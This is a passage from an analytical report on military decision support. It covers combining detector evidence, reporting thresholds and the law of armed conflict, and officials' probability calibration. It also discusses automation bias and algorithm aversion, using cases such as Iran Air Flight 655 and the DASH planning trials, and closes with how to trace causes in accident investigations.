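Now a second detector, with the same error rates, flags the lorry too. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the commander multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds were 2 to 1 and are now 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. The second detector flags 81 of the 90 military vehicles that the first one flagged, but only about two of the 45 civilian ones.

If the second detector runs the same software on a similar camera, whatever fooled the first will fool the second. Both may take a canvas cover for a sign of an army lorry, for example. In the worst case, the second detector flags the same 90 military vehicles and the same 45 civilian ones, so the chance that a flagged vehicle is military stays at 67% and the second report gives the headquarters no new information. Most real pairs fall in between. If the second detector flags 81 of the 90 military vehicles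 and 30 of the 45 civilian ones, the chance rises only to 73%.

Engineers can check for a shared flaw by running the second detector on the civilian vehicles that the first wrongly flagged in tests. If the second detector flags about 5% of them, its usual false alarm rate, the errors look independent. If it flags most of them, its report adds little evidence. Overall agreement between the detectors is a poor guide, since any two good detectors will agree about most military vehicles.

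Human reports can share a flaw in the same way. An analyst who sees the flag before opening the picture is not making an independent judgment, and two intelligence summaries may both rely on footage from one drone. A commander should therefore find out where each report came from before counting it as separate evidence.

If the second detector is independent and does not flag the lorry, the chance that the lorry is military drops from 67% to 17%, because the detector rarely misses military vehicles or flags civilian ones.

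### When to report and when to look again

What to do at 67% depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that reporting a contact sends the brigade's only reconnaissance helicopter to look at it. A false report wastes the flight and leaves other sectors unwatched. A missed military vehicle does less harm, because an outpost further along the road will probably catch it. If the commander judges a false report to be 20 times as costly as a missed vehicle, reporting makes sense only when the odds that the vehicle is military are better than 20 to 1. As a probability:

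threshold = cost of a false report ÷ (cost of a false report + cost of a missed vehicle)

That is 20 ÷ 21, or 95%. Other costs give other thresholds, and the same flag can then lead to a different decision.

| Cost of a false report, relative to a missed vehicle | Threshold | One flag, 2% road (27%) | One flag, 10% road (67%) | Two independent flags, 10% road (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth | 5% | Report | Report | Report |
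| Equal | 50% | Hold | Report | Report |
| 20 times | 95% | Hold | Hold | Report |
| 50 times | 98% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

A commander who is not ready to report can look again, and can use the same costs to decide whether a second look is worthwhile. On the 10% road, the detector flags 135 vehicles. If a false report is 20 times as bad as a missed vehicle, reporting all 135 is as bad as missing 900, because 45 of the reports are false. Reporting none misses 90 vehicles. If an independent detector takes a second look and the post reports only the vehicles that both have flagged, the errors are equivalent to 54 missed vehicles. That is 36 fewer than reporting none, so the second look is worthwhile if examining all 135 vehicles costs less than missing 36.

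On the 2% road, using a second detector would be wasted effort. Even two independent flags would raise the chance to only 87%, which is below the threshold, so the commander would need a third independent flag to report the vehicle. A second detector with the same flaw as the first would not help on either road.

The figures for the harm each error does are guesses, but they do not need to be accurate. After two flags on the 10% road the odds are 36 to 1, so the commander should report the vehicle if a false report is 15 times as bad as a missed vehicle, and also if it is 30 times as bad. A false report is also easy to correct, because the helicopter crew will see a civilian lorry and fly home.

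### Why the sum cannot authorise an attack

The law of armed conflict does not treat the decision to attack as the same sum as the decision to report. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds most states, provides that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". A second rule requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not in military use. The second rule arguably covers an ordinary lorry, and the first covers its driver. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

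A threshold calculation would let the value of a target make up for doubt about what it is. If a commander decided that letting a military lorry escape was 20 times as bad as killing a civilian driver, the probability needed to justify an attack would fall to about 5%, and the calculation would favour attacking lorries that were almost certainly civilian. The law does weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but only in an attack on a military objective, so a target's importance cannot be used to establish that it is one.

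The law does not demand certainty or name a percentage either. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. A commander can still use probability to recognise doubt. At 67%, one such lorry in three is civilian, and it is hard to call that doubt insubstantial. Even the 97% figure holds only if the base rate is right, the detectors are independent and nobody is trying to deceive them.

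The calculation can therefore give a reason to hold fire or to send someone to look, but an attack requires evidence about this particular lorry and a legal judgement on it. An advance control directive instructing a machine to engage anything above 95% probability would replace that judgement with the calculation.

### The accuracy of officials' own estimates

Test records seldom supply every number these calculations need, so staff have to estimate the rest. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security practitioners, which contains 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters of the officials were serving military, and all were attending one of four advanced programmes in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. Each official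 read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller number were forecasts.

The officials were badly overconfident in the 50,408 judgements that they gave as numbers.

| Chance the officials gave | Share of statements that were true |
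|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

All nineteen groups were overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than their judgements about facts. Even when they gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman graded each person with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Take 100 statements that officials rated at 90%, of which 57 were true. The gap is 0.1 for each true statement and 0.9 for each false one, so the score is

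(57 × 0.01 + 43 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.354

If the officials had said 60% each time, the gaps would have been 0.4 and 0.6, and the score

(57 × 0.16 + 43 × 0.36) ÷ 100 = 0.246

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.250. Officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. About one in six did worse than they could expect to do by picking probabilities at random.

Statements the officials rated as likely were still true more often than statements they rated as unlikely. An adviser who always says 50% gives no such information, but the officials' overconfidence cancelled out this benefit. According to Friedman, 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

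The officials also tended to believe the statements they were given. When they said 90%, they were 33 points too high, but when they said 10%, they were only 22 points too low. The wording of the statements might have caused that difference, so Friedman ran an experiment with 280 pairs of opposite questions. For example, one group estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and another estimated the chance of the reverse. The two groups' average estimates should add up to about 100%, but the total averaged 110% across all the pairs. Staff who ask only "Is that lorry military?" are therefore likely to get too high an answer. A simple precaution is to have one officer estimate the chance that it is military and another the chance that it is civilian. If the answers add up to much more than 100%, at least one of them is too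 high.

Some of the overconfidence is easy to remove. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short notice before the survey, which took them two minutes on average. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of the results, and said that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not see the notice, but this was still worse than the 0.250 they could have had by answering 50% every time. The experiment does not show whether a longer course would do more, or how long the effect lasts, since each official took only one survey.

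Friedman cautions that the surveys measure intuition. People put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, and the officials had no colleagues, files or formal methods to help them. He argues that intuition still matters, because first impressions shape later analysis and because tactical decisions often leave no time for anything else. This describes the officer watching the road well, but is less true of a team that spends a fortnight preparing an advance control directive.

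### Analysts who were not confident enough

Carefully prepared professional forecasts can be underconfident instead. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote for policymakers over about six years. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main error was giving probabilities too close to 50%. Events to which they gave a 75% chance happened more often than that. Changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%, would have shrunk the gap between forecasts and outcomes by nearly two-thirds.

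The score breaks down into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first figure is the score the analysts would have received by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is their credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the third is their penalty for miscalibration. Nearly all of their advantage came from knowing their subject.

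A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), this time examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". The forecasts were again well calibrated, with some underconfidence.

The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 and the NATO colonels' 0.280 are not a fair comparison of their skill. The analysts had time, worked in their own field, and decided what was worth forecasting as part of their job. One of their published examples is a fairly safe forecast, giving a 10% chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, but including them with intermediate outcomes raised the score only to 0.090.

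The two bodies of evidence lead to opposite advice. Friedman suggests treating anything that seems likely as nearer to 60% than to 90%, and correcting other people's advice in the same way. That would have made the Canadian reports less accurate, because their 90% estimates should have been nearer 100%. Mandel and Tetlock, in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that intelligence agencies warn against overconfidence without first finding out which way their analysts err. They expect such warnings to produce timid forecasts. Friedman's two-minute notice would carry the same risk in a unit like the Canadian one, because 91% of the notice's benefit came from making people less certain.

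Underconfidence also leads to mistakes. Suppose an analyst says 90% about contacts that turn out to be military 97% of the time. A commander with a 95% threshold will hold back reports that should have gone out. Correcting each source by its own record addresses this. Where there is no record, Friedman's correction is a sensible default for quick judgements outside a person's specialism, but a poor one for forecasts that specialists have worked on for days.

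### Words and numbers

Many staffs avoid the problem by not using numbers. In 1961, American military planners put the Bay of Pigs invasion's odds of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer responsible expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Vague words lose information even when nobody misreads them. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the forecasts became less accurate. Words also can't be multiplied. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave officials several scenarios, including a hostage rescue. In one version, it was "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound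 and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. The other version gave these chances as 65% and 80%, which multiply to only a 52% chance of a successful rescue.

The first of the 2017 experiments tested the common objection that numbers make guesswork look scientific and so encourage rash action. In it, 407 officials at two American military colleges and 1,458 members of the public read about proposed operations and rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information. Numbers did not have this effect. Among members of the public, support for going ahead was about half a point lower when they saw numbers. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, it averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers.

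The result for the other 208 officials is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across their three scenarios (the hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces), numbers lowered support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The only clear drop was in the same version of the hostage rescue that the other officials had read. The finding among officials therefore depends on one scenario, in which multiplying the figures gives an unwelcome answer. Friedman and colleagues say they do not know whether the added caution reflects more careful thought or a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

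In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions about world affairs. Those who had to use numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. With other ways of converting the phrases into numbers, the gap was between 6% and 11%. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half. Officials can also be overconfident when they use words. In Friedman's later surveys, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

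A commander who sets thresholds needs numerical probabilities. The 2017 results suggest getting them from people with a record of accurate estimates, and checking any estimate near 0% or 100% with particular care.

### Single figures, ranges and delay

A single figure does not show how certain staff are of it. If they are sure that 10% of the traffic is military, the probability that flagged traffic is military is 67%. If they know only that the share is between 2% and 10%, that probability could be anywhere from 27% to 67%. Whether this range matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 95%, the whole range falls well below it, so the commander can hold the report without discussing the range. If the threshold is 50%, the range includes it, and an hour spent counting traffic could change the decision.

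If there is no time to count, the commander still needs one number, and has to average the base rates before calculating the chance that a flag is correct. Suppose base rates of 2% and 10% are equally likely. Their average is 6%, which gives a flag a 53% chance of being correct and would mean reporting. Calculating the chance for each base rate first gives 27% and 67%, which average 47% and would mean holding the report. This second figure is too low because flags are more common when there is more military traffic, so the flag itself is evidence for the higher base rate.

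A range can also mislead people about where the true value probably lies. Devitt points out that commanders need to know how the probability is spread within a range, not only its ends. *Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions* (Rydmark and colleagues, 2021) provides an example, though the study was meant to examine something else. It asked 106 Swedish university students, about a third of them new officer cadets, to command an escort taking supplies to 100,000 people in distress. The best estimate of the chance of an ambush was 50% on the first road, with a range of 40% to 70%, and 60% on the second, with a range of 45% to 65%. An ambush on either road would lead to 1,000 deaths. The first road was safer by the best estimates, yet 35% of the students chose the second, most of them because its range was narrower. The middle of both ranges is 55%, so a student who ignored the best estimates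 would have seen the roads as equally dangerous.

The study mainly examined how long the students would wait for better intelligence when 20 people would die for every hour they waited. Just over half decided at once. The other 52 chose to wait, and 34 of them were willing to wait five hours or more. Rydmark and colleagues consider that too long. They reason that the best possible news, a risk of only 40% on the first road, would reduce the expected deaths from 500 to 400, but 100 people would die during a five-hour wait.

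That limit could be too high or too low. Rydmark and colleagues say that information is worth waiting for only if it could change the choice, and good news about the first road would not, because the commander would take that road anyway. On the other hand, the students knew that the intelligence effort was meant to find out the armed groups' real priorities. If it could reveal for certain which roads had an ambush, and the two groups acted independently, the commander would lose 1,000 people only when both roads had one. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the expected deaths would fall from 500 to 300. Waiting would then break even at ten hours. Even so, 22 of the students were willing to wait ten hours or more, which is not a good choice on any reading of the scenario.

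The experiment can't show that the ranges caused the delay, because every student saw ranges. A firm 50% chance of losing 1,000 people would also be an excellent reason to want more intelligence, yet Rydmark and colleagues left out a comparison group on the grounds that nobody would wait if the probability were certain. In the 2017 experiments, which showed no ranges, officials who saw single figures were keener to wait than officials who saw words (4.11 against 3.14 on the seven-point scale). Hiding the range might therefore not make commanders decide any faster, and it would withhold information that at least 48% of the Swedish students used to choose a road.

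The students' explanations suggest a better remedy. Only one of those who waited mentioned that the harm from waiting could outweigh the value of the information. Most of those who gave a reason for the length of their wait related it to the 1,000 deaths in an ambush, as if a large possible loss justified a long delay. Rydmark and colleagues suggest teaching decision-makers to ask how long they can safely wait and whether the news could change their choice. Their paper did not test such training, although Devitt cites it as finding that the training speeds up decisions. The two questions are still useful, and a staff can answer both before an operation by working out how much harm an hour's delay would do and what news would make the commander take the other road.

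## Deciding whether to follow a machine's recommendation

At the sensor post, the detectors supplied evidence and the staff worked out what to do with it. A decision support system often does both, recommending a target, a route or a whole plan. The commander can follow or reject the recommendation, which may be right or wrong.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The commander follows it | Good use of the machine | The machine's error goes through |
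| The commander rejects it | The commander loses good help | The commander catches the error |

Automation bias puts too many cases in the top right of the table, and algorithm aversion puts too many in the bottom left. A single case doesn't prove either one. For example, a commander who follows a machine that is right 97% of the time will occasionally follow a wrong recommendation, despite having good reasons to trust it.

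The usual military example of automation bias is the American Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A less obvious form of the bias is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example of aversion. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

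Training officers to reject more wrong recommendations can easily make them reject more right ones too. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A trusting officer rejects five of the 20 wrong ones and four of the right ones. After a warning about automation bias, the same officer rejects anything that looks odd, which includes 15 of the wrong recommendations and 24 of the right ones. The warning has prevented 10 mistakes and caused 20. It helps overall only if following a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. To reduce both errors, the officer has to know something that distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones, such as that the software ignores cloud.

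Accurate machines make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed an automated system's errors more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate machine may still improve results. If a machine errs in 20% of cases and people catch three-quarters of the errors, 5% of cases go wrong. A machine that errs in 3% of cases does better even if people catch none of its errors.

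### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that account. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis tracked the airliner's height, speed and course accurately, but people had to decide what the aircraft was.

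The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aircraft transponders answer a ship's electronic query with a code, and the airliner's sent only a type of code that any aircraft can send. But one operator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his display's range setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner flew on, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He reported a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large screen. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

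In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout and had reached about 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The large screen could not display altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the spoken report without checking it. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

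*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines another possible explanation, that the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft were swapped. The official timeline gives this some support. The ship first reported the airliner as track 4474, then followed it as track 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 referred to an aircraft 110 miles away. An operator who called up the old number would have read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. However, the official investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

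Flight 655 is therefore a better example of people choosing badly among a machine's readings than of people rejecting its advice. The crew trusted a military code that belonged to something else and neglected the correct altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft harmless. But his ship was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

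After the battle, Crowe at first repeated the crew's mistaken account to the public, saying that the airliner had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the investigation, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators.

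### How West Point cadets took advice

Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 adults from the 2022 study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

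Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. An adviser then gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

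| Share who changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary statistics give overall rates of 14% and 23%, about twice as high, without explaining the difference. By both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

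The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. In this experiment the description of the adviser's testing was worthless, because chance decided whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets will act on information about testing, but doing so helps a commander only if the information is true.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. When they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

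The experiment by Kahn and colleagues does not show how often cadets or the public rejected good advice. The researchers report algorithm aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they counted right advice as rejected whenever a participant did not switch answers. Judging by the number of trials, they included participants who had already answered correctly and so had no reason to switch. The rates therefore do not support their conclusion that both groups were much more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

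The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more robust, but the reason for it is unclear. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% on average, so the average member of the public did barely better than chance and lost little by deferring to an adviser. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, although five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

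They suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better. However, the training was not randomly assigned, and the academy selects its students. Public use of AI also surged in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were more wary of AI to begin with. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the public. In the 2022 survey, automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know a little overestimate what they know. But in the comparison with cadets, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice.

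### When the machine plans better and faster

The adviser in that experiment was often wrong by design. Planning software may be right much more often than the people it advises, as the US Air Force found in a 2025 series of trials called DASH.

The task in the second trial, that summer, was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all the options were viable. In one kind of error, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor that cloud would have blinded. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software as about as accurate as people. One change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

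In the third trial, in September, judges rated 97% of the plans from the best of six tools viable, against 48% of those from people working under stress on unfamiliar problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to produce a plan and the machines less than one. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that no tool was ready for operational use, and that producing options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. One lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

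Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the plausible inventions for which language models are known. The War Zone used that word in its headline about the second trial, but Claude's example was an oversight rather than an invention. The difference matters when checking a plan, because a person can look up an invented airfield but has to think of the cloud unprompted. The third trial does not show that the developers had fixed this weakness, because the simulation could not fully include weather and people added its effects by hand.

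### What a person can add without redoing the work

An officer who has one minute cannot redo 19 minutes of planning. The gap between the work done and the capacity to check it can be much larger. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps in which 20 people using a targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Twenty people can't redo that much work, so they can check only a small part of the tool's output.

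Checking can even make the results worse. Suppose the best tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 970 are viable, and an officer who rejects one must replace it with a human plan that has a 48% chance of being viable. An officer acting on vague unease might reject 18 of the 30 bad plans and 97 of the good ones. About 55 of the 115 replacements would be viable, so the total would fall from 970 to 928. Under these conditions, rejecting a plan makes sense only if it is more than 52% likely to be bad, and vague unease about a machine that errs 3% of the time seldom justifies such a high estimate.

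A narrow check that looks only for infrared weapons under cloud does better. If it catches ten bad plans without rejecting any good ones, the total rises to about 975 good plans. The officer could also ask the machine for another plan, which takes less than a minute. If each new plan had a 97% chance of being viable, even the uneasy officer would end up with about 985 good ones. But a tool that failed to account for the cloud the first time will probably do so again unless the officer mentions it.

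These calculations count all failures as equally bad, but a viable plan to strike the wrong building is worse than no plan. The judges also rated whether plans would work, not whether they were lawful. If waiting does little harm, the officer can reject a doubtful plan without replacing it and needs much less justification to do so.

A person with little time is therefore most useful for supplying what the machine lacks, such as news of a change in the weather, an order that arrived ten minutes ago or a column of refugees on the road, as well as the legal judgement that an attack requires. If there isn't time even for that, requiring a person to press "approve" delays the action and records a formal approval without checking the recommendation. For such cases, the commander should decide beforehand, as in Devitt's scheme, which recommendations the machine may carry out alone and which it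 must hold.

People can learn to decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation, but they tend to decide late. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer before the people had seen its answer, unless they had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain that perfect muting would have brought. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, by which time the AI might already have lost points. Commanders may not be able to learn from a machine's early mistakes as a quiz team can, because those mistakes could do too much harm.

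### Explanations that persuade without informing

An obvious remedy is to have the machine explain its recommendations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer at each stage. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI.

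| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, though no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy or helping them spot mistakes. When a student had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, 34% of the students' answers were right before the explanation and 34% after it.

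In a second experiment, 100 students did similar puzzles in five groups. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether they saw only the AI's answer, a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option. Cohen and colleagues had chosen puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time, so hardly anyone did better by thinking further than by copying its answers. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

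Written explanations did help with questions from the American law school admission test. Among 80 students, those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The explanation group was the only one of the four tested to beat the AI's score of 60%, but it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question, but a paragraph about a pattern of shapes is hard to check against the shapes. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the better results on the verbal task may have come from better explanations. A commander can most safely assume that an explanation is useful when staff can check it against something else. A fluent paragraph about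 why a blurred shape is a missile launcher may only make them more confident.

### Judging first, and other precautions

A common recommendation is that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kahn, Cohen and Gor and their colleagues all used this order in their experiments, but none compared it with showing the advice first, so their experiments do not establish that it improves decisions.

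A person's first judgement affects how they respond to a machine's advice. When Cohen's students disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1, and 36% of the time if they had rated it at 5. People who are committed to their first answer are therefore more likely to reject advice, which helps when they were right and hurts when they were wrong. Judging first probably reduces automation bias but increases aversion to the machine's advice. It suits an officer who knows the subject and works with a machine that is often wrong. It is much less suitable for a novice with an excellent machine.

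An officer who judges first also keeps their judgement independent of the machine's, as an analyst does by looking at the picture before seeing the detector's flag. If there is no time to make a full plan, the officer can spend a minute listing the constraints any acceptable plan must meet, such as weather, fuel and places nobody may strike, and then check the machine's plan against the list. No experiment described here tested this shorter version, but it directs attention to the kind of error found in the second DASH trial.

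People need to take particular care when two machines disagree and one of them supports their own answer. Gor's quiz teams also gave a first answer to some questions before seeing suggestions from two AIs. Overall they used the suggestions well, missing 3.9% of the chances to correct a wrong answer and giving up a right one because of an AI's suggestion 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence was little help, because when people and AI disagreed, it indicated the right answer barely more often than chance.

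Explanations that cited specific clues in the question worked better, making teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Teams also gave weight to features that did not indicate a correct answer, such as the mere presence of quotations, so staff still have to check the evidence cited. On the Vincennes, that would have meant checking one number. Crowe recommended that the air-warfare officers confirm any report that changes the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

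Practice with prompt feedback also seems to help, as it did for people learning to discount an overconfident AI. Over the quiz tournaments, teams' error rate on the questions they discussed fell from 28% to 18%, though weaker teams dropped out before the final rounds, which may explain some of the improvement. A headquarters could get similar feedback by recording its first judgement, the machine's advice, the final decision and, where possible, the truth. After a few hundred cases, it could fill in the table of four outcomes with its own numbers and see which error it makes more often. It would have to follow up some of the advice it rejected, as with a detector's low-scoring contacts.

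## Tracing which human and machine actions caused an outcome

Accident investigations start from records like these. They are the main use for the fourth ability on Devitt's list, understanding the causal chains that link human and machine actions. This ability also helps with planning, because a commander who knows how one accident happened can look for the same chain in the next mission.

Suppose the survey vessel hits a small boat in fog. The investigators could proceed in five steps:

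1. Secure the logs. They copy the data from the vessel, the operator's station and the radio network before anyone restarts or updates the software.
2. Build one timeline of what people and machines did. If the operator seems to have answered an alert before the vessel sent it, one of the clocks is wrong.
3. Ask of each event whether the collision would have happened without it.
4. Ask the same about earlier choices, such as the design, the test conditions, the alert threshold, the orders and the staffing.
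5. Only then ask whether anyone was at fault.

Here is an invented timeline.

| When | Event | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A month before | An engineer raises the score that triggers an alert from 40% to 60%, to reduce false alarms | An alert at 06:05 gives the operator three minutes. Probably no collision |
| The day before | The commander assigns one operator to watch two vessels | A second operator might have seen the boat on camera |
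| 05:50 | Visibility is 800 metres, but salt on the sensor makes it read 1,300 | The vessel obeys its order to stop in fog. Almost certainly no collision |
| 06:05 | The detector scores the boat at 55% and sends no alert | A score above 60% triggers an alert. Probably no collision |
| 06:06 | The operator is looking at the other vessel's pictures | The operator might have seen the boat |
| 06:08 | The vessel hits the boat | |

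Each answer in the last column depends on the alternative the investigators imagine. If they compare the real operator with one who stared at the right screen for three minutes, almost any operator will look like the cause. A fairer comparison is with an operator who divided their attention between two vessels, as the commander had asked.

The engineer's change was a cause of the collision, but it may have been a sensible decision, since people ignore alarms that sound too often. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) borrows a distinction between five kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns which event brought about another, and moral responsibility concerns who must answer for it. The others are legal liability, the duty that goes with a role, and the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. On Devitt's account, someone who caused harm is to blame only if the action was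 faulty and they had the necessary knowledge, capability and free choice. The fault is recklessness if they foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it, and negligence if they never considered a probable harm.

### Records that must already exist

Investigators can only secure what somebody arranged to record. For a machine that acts unsupervised, that means at least:

- the raw sensor data as well as the machine's conclusions;
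- what the operator's display showed, what the operator did and what people said;
- the software version, operating mode and thresholds in use;
- the orders, and who changed them;
- when the communication links worked;
- test results and earlier fault reports;
- staffing and training records.

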